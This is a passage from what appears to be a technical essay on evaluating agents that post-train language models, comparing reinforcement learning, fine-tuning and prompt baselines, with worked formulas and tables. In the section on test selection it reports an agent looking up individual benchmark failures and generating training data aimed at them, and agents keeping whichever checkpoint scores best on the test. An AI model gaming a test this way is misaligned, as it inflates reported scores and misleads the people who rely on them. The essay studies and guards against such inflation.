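Gains from RL on base models held up better. In the re-run, three models trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B beat it by 12 to 15 points on MATH-500, close to the 13.9-point gain that remained for *Spurious Rewards* with correct rewards. Their gains on AIME were less solid. LIMR gained 10 points on the 2024 questions but lost about 1 on the 2025 questions, and Liu and colleagues' model gained 7.3 points on the 2024 questions but only 0.1 on the 2025 questions. Hochlehnert and colleagues call this overfitting to the older test. Most RL models also scored below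 Qwen's official instruct versions. The main exception was Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B, which beat the official model on five of the six tests.

The gains from SFT were the most reliable. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on worked reasoning written by a stronger model produced OpenThinker-7B, which scored 18.2 points higher on AIME 2024 and 18.7 points higher on AIME 2025. A bad prompt is unlikely to explain these gains, since the starting model was already instruction-tuned and the re-run used its proper chat template.

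A standard re-run can still underestimate a base model. Hochlehnert and colleagues tested without worked examples and measured 3.3% on MATH-500 for Qwen2.5-1.5B, compared with 57.5% for its instruct version. When Lyu (2026) tested the same base model in *Same Answer, New Box*, nearly all of its outputs ran to the token limit, so the 3.3% is probably a poor measure of its mathematical ability. The 64.3% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B is also below the 69.0% that model scored when given only the question. If the first table used 69.0% as the starting score, the gain from random rewards would be only 1.8 points, and the model trained on format rewards would score 3.2 points below the untrained one.

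### The same outputs, scored twice

To avoid comparing numbers from different papers, Lyu generated outputs from released models, before and after RL, and scored each output twice. The first scoring used answer extractors copied from public evaluation code, several of which look for a letter in a box. The second used a single extractor that accepts a clearly stated answer in a box or in ordinary text.

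Qwen2.5-7B, for example, answered an ARC-Challenge question with a sentence saying that B was correct, and the RL-trained version gave the same answer in a box. An extractor that reads only boxes marks the first wrong and the second right. Over 500 questions, the gain from RL is 30.6 points with this extractor and 9.8 with a more flexible one. The other 20.8 points come from the change in where the model writes its answer.

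Lyu calls the share of a gain that disappears in this way the format share:

format share = (gain with the public extractor − gain with the flexible extractor) / gain with the public extractor.

The format share here is 20.8 / 30.6 = 68%. Across four pairs of 7B models and three multiple-choice tests outside mathematics, the average gain fell from 22.5 points to 4.0, a format share of 82%. The share was 77% when language models, rather than Lyu's extractor, read the answers. Asking for a box in the prompt lowered the share only to 79%, because the base models still boxed their answers less often than the trained ones did.

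These gains come from Lyu's own prompts and pairings of extractor and test, not the ones the models' developers published. The pooled figure covers only comparisons with a clear gain, and including every comparison with any gain or loss lowers it to 75%. The result also depends on the model and the test. A 32B pair trained with a different recipe showed almost no format gain. The 7B models also showed almost none on MATH-500 and GSM8K with extractors that read the last box, because they boxed nearly all their readable answers both before and after RL. Better parsing alone would therefore not have raised every low mathematics baseline. In some cases, the prompt made the model reason worse.

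### Can a model learn from coin flips?

*Spurious Rewards* reported that training with random rewards raised a model's MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards (28.8 in an earlier version of the paper). The paper became controversial because random rewards should teach a model nothing. In GRPO, they make a wrong answer as likely as a right one to beat its group's average, so the updates should cancel out over many questions. Random rewards often failed to improve other model families, such as Llama 3 and OLMo 2.

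The proposed explanation is a bias in the training algorithm, GRPO, which stops rewarding an increase in a token's probability once it has grown by a fixed proportion, say 20%. A token that starts at 10% reaches this limit at 12%, but one that starts at 90% never does, because its limit would be 108%. Random updates can therefore raise the probability of common tokens further than that of rare ones, which strengthens the model's existing tendencies.

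One such habit is writing solutions as Python code without running it, which Qwen2.5-Math models did in 65% of their answers before training and more than 90% after. Before training, 60.9% of answers with code were right, compared with 28.0% of answers without code. If every answer had used code, with the same accuracy as before, the score would have risen from 49.4% to 60.9%. That is 11.5 of the 21.4 points gained, so the extra code explains at most about half of the improvement.

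Oertell, Zhan and colleagues tested GRPO directly. With random rewards, it raised the score with one random seed and lowered it with another, while two algorithms without this kind of bias left the score flat, as theory predicts. In a toy problem with two equally good options, GRPO also favoured whichever was already more likely. In this account, random rewards amplify a model's existing habits, good or bad, so the 21-point gain partly reflects luck.

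Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, disagree about the mechanism. They derive an upper limit on the bias and argue that the bias is too small to teach the model anything. They find that it instead makes the model's outputs less varied, which isn't enough to improve the score by itself. They also got gains from random rewards with Llama and QwQ models, contrary to the claim that the effect is specific to Qwen. In the appendix, they note that Shao and colleagues' prompt did not ask for a boxed answer, which changes the baseline score.

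The second explanation is contamination. *Reasoning or Memorization?* gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B only the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. The model reproduced the missing text exactly for 54.6% of the problems and answered 53.6% correctly. The figures for Llama 3.1 8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On problems published after Qwen2.5, Qwen's figures fell to 0% and 2%. This is strong evidence that the model had seen the test. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that training with meaningless rewards switches the model from reasoning to retrieving stored answers. Lambert, a co-author of *Spurious Rewards*, suspects broader exposure, in which the training data included many variations on the benchmark questions. In *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, he points out that the model stays accurate when the numbers in those questions change, which such exposure might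 explain.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) offer a third explanation in *Mirage or Method?*. They tried several surprising training methods on different models and tasks, and found that many work only when the starting model is already strong at the task, measured by how often at least one of several attempts is right. On harder tasks, those methods taught the models little, while ordinary RL still worked. If so, the Qwen results would be real but specific to models that need little further training.

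The three accounts can all be partly true, and Gupta and Joshi still call the question open. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) treats improvement under random rewards as a sign of what a model could already reach from the information in its prompt. When researchers trained two versions of OLMo 2 on the same outputs and the same random rewards, one changed more than the other.

*Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, the original authors' reply to criticism of their baseline, reports that putting meaningless placeholder text in the prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points without any training. This may be the most useful result for anyone choosing a prompt. The placeholder text beat both Qwen's default prompt and the one from Hochlehnert and colleagues' re-run. The reply acknowledges that such sensitivity makes scores from different papers hard to compare. Its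 results also support the critics, since placeholder text raised the score more than training on format rewards did (16.4 points) and nearly as much as training on random rewards (21.4 points).

In the February 2026 revision of *Spurious Rewards*, Shao and colleagues wrote that the gains from random rewards did not reflect "genuine capability improvements". The ICML 2026 version recommends testing RL methods on several model families and adding a run with spurious rewards as a control.

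### What this means for judging agents

Evaluators should work on the untrained model's prompt first. In the re-run of Liu and colleagues' models, better settings changed the untrained scores by 14 to 19 points and the trained ones by less than 1. Evaluators should still run both models under both sets of settings, which takes two extra evaluations and answers the objection that Chandak and colleagues couldn't answer. They should also save every output so that others can rescore the answers with a different extractor, as Lyu did.

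If an agent used RL, rerunning its script with coin-flip rewards is an easy way to test whether the correct answers mattered. Oertell and colleagues' results suggest doing this with more than one seed. Agents use SFT more often. A comparable control for SFT would be to train on the same examples with the answers shuffled between questions, so that the model can learn the format but few correct answers. If a gain persists under either control, something other than learning from correct answers must explain it.

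The choice of base model also matters. Qwen2.5-Math was trained on so much mathematics, and probably on the test itself, that almost any intervention raised its score. Two of the four base models in PostTrainBench are from Qwen's next generation, but the agents beat few-shot prompting by more on the other two, so there is no sign that the agents' results depend on the same effect.

The comparison with agents is loose in other respects. The RL researchers chose their own prompts and scorers, so a low starting score was their mistake. An agent on PostTrainBench has to use a template that someone else chose. Rank and colleagues also published few-shot scores beside the zero-shot ones, so anyone who quotes only the zero-shot gain is leaving out a published result.

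Agents also rely mostly on SFT, sometimes with a stronger model's answers, and SFT did best in Hochlehnert and colleagues' re-run. The gains also differ in size. If the starting score were measured 15 points too low, correcting it would erase most of the RL gains in this section but leave at least half of the lead that Lim and colleagues' improved agent had over few-shot prompting on GSM8K and HumanEval.

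## Give prompting the same resources as the agent

To find out what changing the weights added, an evaluator has to give the prompt the same resources as the agent. A person can build a decent few-shot prompt in an afternoon, while the PostTrainBench agent has ten hours, an H100, unrestricted web access and a scoring script it can run any number of times. Across the 1,338 runs that Lim and colleagues analysed, agents scored their models 13.8 times per run on average. If the trained model beats the prompt by 5 points, some of that lead may come from the extra effort rather than from changing the weights.

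### What to match

| Resource | What a PostTrainBench agent has | What the prompted baseline should get |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled examples | Any public dataset except the test | The same datasets, for prompts or for a search |
| Scoring calls | As many as fit into ten hours | As many scored answers as the agent used |
| Compute | One H100, plus the agent's own tokens | The same GPU hours and tokens, spent on finding a prompt |
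| Outside data and models | The web, text the agent writes, open models it runs locally | The same sources |
| Human effort | Written instructions, and in some systems a library of recipes | Equal hours of prompt writing, or equal recipes |

It is better to match prompting to the resources an agent used, as recorded in its logs, than to what the rules allowed. Rank and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Codex typically stopped within two to three hours, and Opus 4.5 levelled off after about five. Scoring is best counted in answers rather than evaluations, since an agent can limit an evaluation to 20 questions. In the HumanEval run described earlier, the later checks used 150 questions each. At that size, 13.8 evaluations come to about 2,070 scored answers, which is plenty for a prompt search.

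Help from stronger models is easy to overlook. When Opus 4.5 trained Gemma-3-4B for HealthBench, it wrote some of the patients' questions and the answers itself, so the small model learned from a much larger one. A fair comparison would let the prompt include examples written by Opus too. *P^2O* (2026), which combines prompt search with RL, measures this kind of help in tokens. The larger model used under 0.5 million tokens for the prompt search and about 14 million to write training data for a fine-tuned comparison model. *P^2O* also counts every answer generated during the search. It uses six answers per training question for RL and two for the search, and compares the result with plain RL using eight.

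Human effort can add several points to an agent's score. Lim and colleagues' improved agent averaged 48.6 with its library of training recipes and 43.6 without it. Gao and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 ready-made instructions for each stage of the work and downloaded useful datasets in advance. It scored 26.2 on PostTrainBench, compared with 19.0 on the public list. Other settings also differed, so the 7-point difference can't all be attributed to this help, but a prompt writer who starts from scratch has no such help.

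Resources can rarely be matched exactly, and when they can't, prompting should get more than the agent. *Is it RL or Data?* (2026) similarly favors the baseline when comparing two training methods. It gave the baseline, fine-tuning on a model's own correct answers, 27 tuning runs, while RL got one recipe and no tuning. *RLPE* (2026) trains a model to write prompts and compares it with search tools that could choose their final prompt using a validation set the trained model never saw. If training beats a prompt that had more help, the difference in resources can't explain the lead, but if training loses, that difference might be the reason.

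### Is the agent selecting on the test?

Rank and colleagues say they score the final model on a held-out test set, but details in their paper suggest that the agent's own script uses the same questions. HumanEval has only 164 problems, and the agent above scored its checkpoints on 150 of them. Opus 4.6 looked up individual BFCL failures by item number and generated training data aimed at them. Rank and colleagues count that as contamination, but their rules for the judge let an agent view the test questions and use them for evaluation. An agent can therefore keep whichever checkpoint scores best on the test without breaking any rule.

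To check this on another benchmark, an evaluator can compare the question texts in the agent's evaluation logs with those in the final test. If they overlap, the reported score is probably too high. Suppose an agent has *k* equally good checkpoints and submits the one with the best score on *n* questions. The expected inflation is about

m_k × √(p(1 − p) / n),

where p is the true accuracy and m_k is the expected maximum of *k* draws from a standard normal distribution. For four checkpoints, roughly the average number of training jobs per run, m_k is 1.03. On HumanEval at 30% accuracy, that comes to 3.7 points. On GSM8K, with 1,319 questions and 50% accuracy, it is 1.4. These are upper estimates, because checkpoints from the same run tend to fail on the same questions, and their scores then differ less by chance.

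Giving the prompt the same access to the test would make the comparison more even, but both scores would still be inflated. A better solution is to give both sides development questions that are separate from the test. *Strategist* (2026), a system in which an agent searches for reasoning strategies, uses four sets. The agent sees everything in the training set but only average scores on the validation set. A third set, hidden from the agent, helps to choose the final strategy, and the test set is used only for the reported score. For most benchmarks, the first three sets have 100 questions each and the test set has about 200. AIME 2025 has only 30 questions, so its development questions would have to come from earlier competitions.

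### Many examples in a long prompt

The simplest way to use more labelled data is to put more of it in the prompt. Context windows used to be too small for this. *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning* (Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues, 2023) compared prompting with training, and 32 examples from one dataset exceeded the models' 2,048-token windows. A 32,000-token window holds 128 worked arithmetic examples of 150 tokens each (19,200 tokens), with ample room for the question and answer.

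A sensible procedure is to build prompts with 8, 32 and 128 examples, each containing the smaller ones, and score all three on development questions. If the score is still rising at 128, more examples are worth trying. A small base model may handle long texts badly, so the longest prompt that fits isn't always the best. The earlier advice on balance, order and answer format still applies, and a single badly formatted dataset can now put a hundred badly formatted examples in the prompt.

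Many datasets give a final answer without the working. The starting model can write the missing solutions itself, from a short prompt, and the evaluator keeps those that reach the right answer. *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (Agarwal, Singh et al., 2024) called this reinforced in-context learning and found it effective on hard reasoning tasks. Using this method also makes the comparison fairer, because agents often build training data the same way.

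### Examples retrieved for each question

Retrieval selects examples for each question instead of using the same fixed set for all of them, so each prompt can draw on thousands of labelled questions while containing only eight.

An embedding model first turns every labelled question into a vector, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meaning. For a test question with vector q, the software computes

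similarity(q, x) = (q · x) / (|q| |x|)

for each labelled question's vector x, takes the eight highest, and puts the closest match last, next to the test question. The rest of the prompt stays the same.

For the question about egg boxes, the search may return other questions about eggs when the useful ones are about multiplying and then subtracting. Reading twenty retrieved sets will show whether this is happening. Embedding each labelled question together with its worked solution can help, but the test question has no solution to match against, so the only way to tell whether it does is to compare scores on the development set.

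Leaks are more dangerous with retrieval than in training, because retrieval will find any test question in the pool and put its answer in the prompt. The evaluator should first remove near-duplicates of test questions from the pool, then read the most similar matches that remain.

### Automatic prompt search

A search program can also write the prompt by repeatedly testing a version and revising it in light of the mistakes. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes a widely used method of this kind. It needs a starting prompt, labelled questions, a scorer, a limit on how many answers are scored, and a second language model to revise the prompt. The method doesn't change the weights of the model being tested.

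1. Split the labelled questions into a feedback set, for finding mistakes, and a selection set, for comparing prompts.
2. Run the starting prompt on the whole selection set and record its score on each question.
3. Pick a prompt from the pool to improve. (At first the pool holds only one.)
4. Run that prompt on a small batch from the feedback set. Keep the outputs, the scores and any text from the scorer, such as "no boxed answer found" or a compiler error.
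5. Show all of this to the second model and ask it for a better prompt.
6. Run the new prompt on the same batch. If the average score doesn't improve, discard it.
7. If it does improve, run it on the whole selection set and add it to the pool.
8. Return to step 3 until the budget runs out, then submit the prompt with the best average on the selection set.

Step 3 can pick a prompt with a lower average score than the best one so far. Suppose the selection set has four questions. Prompt A solves the first three, prompt B solves only the fourth, and prompt C solves only the first. GEPA drops C because A does at least as well on every question and better on two. It then picks A or B in proportion to the number of questions on which each is among the best, so it picks A with probability 3/4 and B with probability 1/4. B has a much lower average, but it contains something A lacks that helps with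 the fourth question. GEPA can also merge two prompts from the pool.

The prompts can become quite detailed. One prompt search began with a single line asking for a search query and ended with instructions for finding what the first document had left out, such as looking up a whole region when that document covers only a small parish.

The optimizer's results depend heavily on its budget. With 100 selection questions and batches of three, step 2 uses 100 scored answers, a failed revision uses 6 and a successful one uses 106. A budget of 250 therefore covers step 2, one successful revision and seven failed ones. *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?* (2026) found that at 250 calls, GEPA returned its five-word starting prompt unchanged in 15 of 21 runs. At 1,000 calls, it did so in only 5% of runs, and the average score was 4.8 points higher. Evaluators should therefore check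 whether the "optimized" prompt differs from the original. The roughly 2,070 answers in an average PostTrainBench run would be enough to avoid most cases of an unchanged prompt.

Even with a larger budget, the search can fail to improve the prompt. *When Does LLM Orchestration Pay Off?* (2026) gave every method the same 100 training questions and at most 750 scoring calls. On one mathematics test, GEPA's search didn't improve on the starting prompt, and a handwritten prompt did slightly better. The best prompts from the other methods should therefore be tested against the searched prompt on the same development questions.

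Agrawal and colleagues tested GEPA on Qwen3 8B and GPT-4.1 Mini, which both follow instructions. A base model may not follow detailed instructions, so the search for a base model's prompt should start from a working few-shot prompt, and the model that rewrites it should be allowed to change the examples, labels and separators as well as the instructions.

### The same agent, allowed to change only the prompt

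The closest control for agent-driven fine-tuning is a second run of the same agent, with the same hours, hardware, web access and data, in which it may change the prompt but not the weights. Both runs then have the same capacity for finding data, writing code and learning from mistakes. The March results for PostTrainBench don't include such a run. Its instructions could be:

```
Improve the score of {model} on {benchmark} by changing its prompt.
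Do not change the weights of any model.

Submit: a prompt template, worked examples, an optional pool of
examples for retrieval, stop strings and sampling settings.

Limits per question: 20,000 input tokens and one answer.
No calls to other language models while answering.
```

The limits per question are necessary because an agent could otherwise build a system that samples a hundred answers and takes a vote, or that sends the question to a stronger model. The trained model needs the same limits. Retrieval can use a small embedding model, which the report should name. A checksum of the weight files shows whether the agent has changed them.

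*VeRO* (2026), a test environment for agents that improve other agents, has rules that would suit both runs. An agent gets eight evaluations on the training questions and eight on the validation questions. It may read individual answers and errors for the training questions, but sees only average scores for the validation questions. *VeRO* also shows agents their average test score, which allows the selection described above. A stricter version would keep the test questions off the agent's machine.

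Agents rarely abandon their first strategy, so a prompt-only agent might spend ten hours rewording one instruction. A short guide to long prompts, retrieval and search would make that less likely. The training agent should then get a guide of similar quality. Both agents should also get the same number of runs, because the best of three runs has an advantage over a single run.

A third version, in which the agent may change both the prompt and the weights, is worth the extra expense. Suppose the prompt-only agent scores 40, the training-only agent 50, and the agent with both options 56. Training beats prompting by 10 points, but it adds 16 for someone who already has the best prompt. If the third agent scored only 50, the prompt would have added nothing to the trained model. PostTrainBench can't measure how much the prompt adds, because its rules don't let the agent edit the template around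 its trained model.

### Who wins when the resources match?

Early comparisons usually matched one resource and left another unequal. *Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning Is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning* (Liu, Tam and colleagues, 2022) introduced T-Few, a recipe that froze an 11-billion-parameter model and trained only small vectors that rescale its internal signals. T-Few scored 72.4% on unseen tasks, against 66.6% for the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 with examples in its prompt. But T-Few started from T0, a model already trained on a wide range of instructions, and GPT-3 had no such training, so some of T-Few's lead may come from its starting model.

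Mosbach and colleagues gave fine-tuning and prompting the same number of examples. They either trained each of seven OPT models, from 125 million to 30 billion parameters, on 16 examples or put 16 examples in its prompt, and repeated this with ten draws of examples. The two methods did about equally well on questions like the training ones. The gaps were larger on a test designed to catch models that judge by overlapping words. With examples from RTE, a dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another, fine-tuning scored 12 points higher than prompting for the 6.7-billion-parameter model and 11 points higher for the 13-billion one. Prompting scored 2 points higher for the 30-billion model.

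Training on "16 examples" still used many more than 16 labels, because the trained models' results came from the checkpoint with the best accuracy on the full validation set. The prompts, by contrast, used one fixed wording. In a separate experiment, Mosbach and colleagues found that 50 labelled questions were enough to recognize a good checkpoint, so even a small number of extra labels can give training an unfair advantage.

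When labels are scarce, retrieval can do very well. *Selective Annotation Makes Language Models Better Few-Shot Learners* (Su, Kasai et al., 2022) chose a varied set of questions for people to label, then retrieved the most similar ones for each test question. Across ten tasks, this matched fine-tuning methods that needed 10 to 100 times as many labels. *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (2024) gave Gemini 1.5 Pro hundreds or thousands of examples. These long prompts came close to fine-tuning on translation into Bemba and Kurdish, though fine-tuning was slightly better in Kurdish. All four studies are now mostly of historical interest for anyone choosing a method, because the models are several generations old and the short context windows that limited prompting are gone.

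GEPA's results are more relevant to current systems. Agrawal and colleagues compared it with GRPO on Qwen3 8B across six tasks, including mathematics, instruction following and questions that require several documents. GRPO used 24,000 sampled answers, and GEPA needed up to 35 times fewer. The 2026 conference version of *GEPA* reports that the prompt search scored 6 percentage points higher on average and up to 19 points higher. However, GEPA received more information per answer, because its search used the reasoning and error messages while GRPO received only one number.

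The result looks different with longer training. In *Learning, Fast and Slow*, Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues (2026), with Agrawal again a lead author, ran RL until it stopped improving or reached 1,500 steps. In a second version, they alternated RL with GEPA. They say that prompt search alone typically can't match the gains from training. The table gives the ceilings they estimated by fitting a curve to each run.

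| Task | RL alone | RL alternating with prompt search |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the output of code | 43.0 | 47.4 |
| Mathematics | 46.4 | 49.2 |
| Checking claims against several documents | 17.3 | 25.0 |

The combination also reached RL's best score with a third as many steps on two of the tasks and about 70% as many on mathematics. Averaged over the three tasks, its scores levelled off higher than those of prompt search or RL alone. These plateaus are extrapolated past the last training step, so they are less certain than measured scores.

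The two papers don't really contradict each other, because prompt search improves quickly and then levels off, and RL probably needs more than 24,000 answers to overtake it. Ten hours on one GPU allows little training, so a searched prompt should be a serious rival to the agents on PostTrainBench. But the agents mostly use SFT, often on data from better models, and neither paper compares prompt search with that. Until someone runs the prompt-only agent, it is unclear how much of GPT-5.6 Sol's 18-point lead over few-shot prompting would remain.

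In a third result, *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Bhat (2026) kept a model of about 30 billion parameters frozen and searched for a program to run around it, using about 100 examples per task. The program could break up a request, order the steps and check each one. On coding and customer-service tests, it beat RL at a matched budget by an average of 27.8 points. But the program calls small language models that Bhat had trained on 19,627 synthetic examples, and the RL models were published checkpoints that matched on either data or size. The result is evidence that software around a model can help more than training it, but it isn't a prompt-only baseline. The rules for a prompt-only baseline should state whether such software is allowed.

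### When training pays for itself

If a trained model and a prompted one are equally accurate, the choice comes down to cost. Training costs money once, while worked examples cost money with every query. The number of queries at which training pays off is

N = C / (t × c × (1 − h × d)),

where C is the cost of training minus the cost of finding the prompt, t is the number of example tokens per query, and c is the price of one input token. The last factor allows for prompt caching. Providers can store the computation for a beginning that many prompts share and charge less when it comes up again. Here h is the share of example tokens that come from the cache and d is the discount on them.

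The HumanEval run cost $4.62 in API charges and about $28 for the GPU, at the $3 an hour that Rank and colleagues assume, so C is about $33 if the prompt costs next to nothing. The other values are assumptions: $0.05 per million input tokens, 150 tokens per example, and a 90% cache discount.

| Prompt | Example tokens per query | Break-even without caching | Break-even with full caching |
|---|---|---|---|
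| 8 fixed examples | 1,200 | 550,000 queries | 5.5 million queries |
| 8 retrieved examples | 1,200 | 550,000 queries | Caching rarely applies |
| 128 fixed examples | 19,200 | 34,000 queries | 344,000 queries |

Caching saves the most in absolute terms on long fixed prompts. It saves little with retrieval, because the examples change with each question, so the prompts share only a short beginning. With partial caching, the break-even point lies between those for no caching and full caching. If 90% of the tokens come from the cache, prompting with eight fixed examples costs as much as the training after about 2.9 million queries.

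In contrast, Liu, Tam and colleagues found that training T-Few took about as much computation as answering 20 questions with GPT-3 and a few-shot prompt. T-Few needed less computation mostly because GPT-3 is 16 times as large as the model it uses, so this result is of little help in comparing training and prompting on the same model.

Hosting a trained model can cost more than the prompt tokens it saves. If the model needs its own GPU at $2.50 an hour while a shared service already offers the starting model, the extra cost is about $1,800 a month. At a saving of $0.00006 per query, it takes 30 million queries a month to cover hosting alone, before recovering any of the training cost. A company that hosts its own models either way doesn't have this extra cost, and its saving per query is the cost of the GPU time that the examples would take up, rather than their token price.

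Accuracy usually matters more than either. If a right answer is worth one cent more than a wrong one, a 5-point lead for the fine-tuned model is worth $0.0005 per query, about eight times the uncached cost of eight examples. Adding that to the saving lowers the break-even point from 550,000 queries to about 59,000 without caching, and from 5.5 million to about 65,000 with it. A better prompt that closes the 5-point gap removes this advantage, so whether the training was worth paying for can easily depend on how much was spent on finding one.

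## Test whether a gain over prompting is new capability

An agent's model can beat the best available prompt for three reasons. Training may have made the model more reliable at something it could already do. For example, it might now get the egg question right in four attempts out of five, up from one in five. Training may also have added a skill, so that the model now solves a type of problem that it never solved in hundreds of attempts before training. Or the model may only fit the test, because it was trained on the questions or learned some quirk of the scorer, in which case its lead disappears on similar questions from elsewhere.

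A single gain can mix all three. The difference between reliability and skill is also a matter of degree. A model that goes from one correct answer in 10,000 attempts to one in two has in practice gained something new, even if it could already produce the right answer. But an evaluator can usually find out which explanation accounts for most of a gain.

### Run both models with and without examples

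The comparisons so far use three scores: the untrained model's score without examples (Z), its score with examples (F), and the trained model's score without examples (A). Adding the trained model's score with examples (G) completes a crossed design, in which both models answer the same questions with both prompts.

A − Z is the effect of training when neither model gets examples in its prompt, and G − F is the effect when both do. If training mainly taught the model what the examples already show, such as where to put the answer, G − F will be much smaller than A − Z. In the invented results below, the untrained model always scores 10% without examples (Z) and 45% with them (F).

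| Trained model | A | G | A − Z | G − F | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 46 | 47 | 36 | 2 | Training did the same job as the examples |
| Q | 60 | 61 | 50 | 16 | Training did that job and added something else |
| R | 60 | 72 | 50 | 27 | Training helped, and the examples still add to it |
| S | 25 | 60 | 15 | 15 | Training improved the answers but not their format |
| T | 60 | 38 | 50 | −7 | The trained model can't use these examples |

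Model P's lead is only 2 points when both models get examples, but Model Q still leads by 16. Examples barely help Model Q any more, so training has probably taught it whatever the examples provided.

A report that gives only A would make Q and R look identical. But with examples, R reaches 72%, perhaps because the examples show a method that the training data didn't cover. The fair comparison for R is between 72% and 45%, since anyone who can add examples to one model can add them to the other.

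Model S is the easiest to misjudge. When both models get the few-shot examples, which fix the output format, it scores 15 points higher than the model it was trained from. Without the examples it scores 25%, which is 20 points below the few-shot baseline, and that comparison alone would suggest that the agent's training did less than a prompt. An agent could get this result by training on good solutions in a layout that the scorer can't parse.

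Model T gets worse when it is shown examples, and training can cause this. In *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting In-Context Learning*, Lee, Sohn and Lee (2026) analysed a much simplified transformer that predicts a number from d input numbers, where a hidden linear rule relates the inputs to the output. The examples in its prompt are inputs with their correct outputs. Before fine-tuning, the model can work out any such rule from enough examples, but it can't predict anything useful without them. Fine-tuning all its attention weights on one rule, without examples, makes the model predict that rule's outputs perfectly, apart from random noise, when its prompt has no examples. When the prompt does have examples, the fine-tuned model does as badly as the original model did without them.

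The damage is much smaller if fine-tuning changes only the value matrix, the weights that determine what information attention passes on. For 16 input numbers (d = 16), 10% of the avoidable error remains with no examples in the prompt, from 2/(d + 4), and 0.25% remains with very many, from 1/(d + 4)². Real models are far more complicated, but Lee and colleagues found the same tendencies in experiments on real datasets. Agents that use full SFT change all the weights, so their models are worth checking for this damage.

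The examples may also have caused the drop. A model that an agent has trained to reason at length inside a chat template may do badly when prompted with eight short plain-text solutions. The evaluator can rewrite the examples in the trained model's own format and style and rerun the test. If the score recovers, the first set of examples was unsuitable. If it doesn't, a few-shot run on an unrelated task will show whether training has damaged the model's general ability to learn from a prompt. The 60% is still a valid score for use without examples, but someone who plans to prompt the model with examples should know about the drop.

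### Sample many answers to each question

The crossed design can't tell whether Q's 16 points come from a new skill or from better use of an old one. Sampling many answers to each question gives some evidence. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model gets a question right with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

A question with p = 2% looks almost hopeless on a single attempt, but its pass@256 is over 99%.

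Since p is unknown, evaluators draw n answers (at least k), count the c correct ones, and compute

estimated pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of all possible sets of k answers that contain no correct one. Suppose 2 of 16 answers are correct and k is 4. The fraction is 1,001 / 1,820 = 0.55, so the estimate is 0.45. Putting 2/16 into the first formula as p would give 0.41, and this shortcut is too low on average. The score for a test is the average over its questions.

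If training only made a model more reliable, the trained model should lead at k = 1 and the untrained model should catch up as k grows. If training added a skill, the trained model should stay ahead.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after RL on mathematics, code and questions about images, with up to 1,024 answers per question. The trained models led with one attempt per question (k = 1), but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On AIME 2024, one trained 7B model solved 19 of the 30 problems at least once, while its base model solved 23, including all 19.

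Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, found much the same on 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025.

| Model | Test | pass@1 before RL | pass@1 after RL | pass@256 before RL | pass@256 after RL | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Omni-MATH | 10.2 | 28.3 | 69.1 | 63.9 | Yue and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH-500 | 34.5 | 76.3 | 96.2 | 95.4 | Yue and colleagues |
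| Qwen3-4B | AIME | 10.3 | 19.8 | 61.6 | 61.4 | Zhang and colleagues |
| Qwen3-8B | AIME | 19.8 | 28.3 | 68.3 | 66.8 | Zhang and colleagues |

In all four rows, RL made a correct answer much more likely on the first attempt but didn't increase the number of problems solved within 256 attempts. If RL mostly brings out what a model can already do, it is also less surprising that random rewards sometimes raised scores.

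Yue and colleagues deliberately gave the base models no worked examples. This exaggerates the gain at k = 1. Qwen2.5-7B starts at 34.5% on MATH-500 in their results, but it scored 64.6% in Hochlehnert and colleagues' re-run. However, the result at large k is more convincing because the base models caught up even with a poor prompt.

### When a high pass@k is only guessing

On a question with four options, 16 random guesses have a 99% chance of including the right answer, so a high pass@16 on GPQA isn't evidence that a model can solve the questions. Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would score 0.1% at k = 1, but 23% at k = 256 and 64% at k = 1,024. A model's guesses are rarely that random, so its chances could be higher if it rules out some answers or lower if it repeats the same wrong one.

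Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025) report in *Beyond Pass@k* that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved every problem in a set of probability problems at least once in 8,192 attempts, when the set had only 30 different answers. They propose measuring Cover@τ instead, which is the share of questions that a model gets right in at least a fraction τ of its attempts, so that one lucky answer in a thousand attempts doesn't count.

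By this measure, RL clearly helped. On five kinds of mathematics problem that differed from the training problems, GRPO raised the share of questions the model got right at least a fifth of the time from 14.9% to 22.7%, and the share it got right at least four-fifths of the time from 1.1% to 12.0%. Pass@k at very large k would have hidden the increase in problems solved with even modest reliability.

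Guessing doesn't fully explain Yue and colleagues' results. They read the base model's correct answers to the hardest GSM8K questions it had solved, and for 24 of 25 questions at least one answer had valid reasoning. Their coding results followed the same pattern, and a program is very unlikely to pass a set of tests by luck. For routine comparisons, *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends a k between 2 and 32, where repeated guessing matters less, though even that range is too high for multiple-choice questions.

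### Training that raised both scores

Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) got a different result in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*. They pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model and applied RL directly to checkpoints saved during pretraining. This raised both pass@1 and pass@32 on GSM8K. At a checkpoint that had seen only 4 billion tokens, pass@1 rose from about 2% to about 18%. These are gains over a few-shot baseline, because the base checkpoints had eight worked examples in their prompts and the trained models had none.

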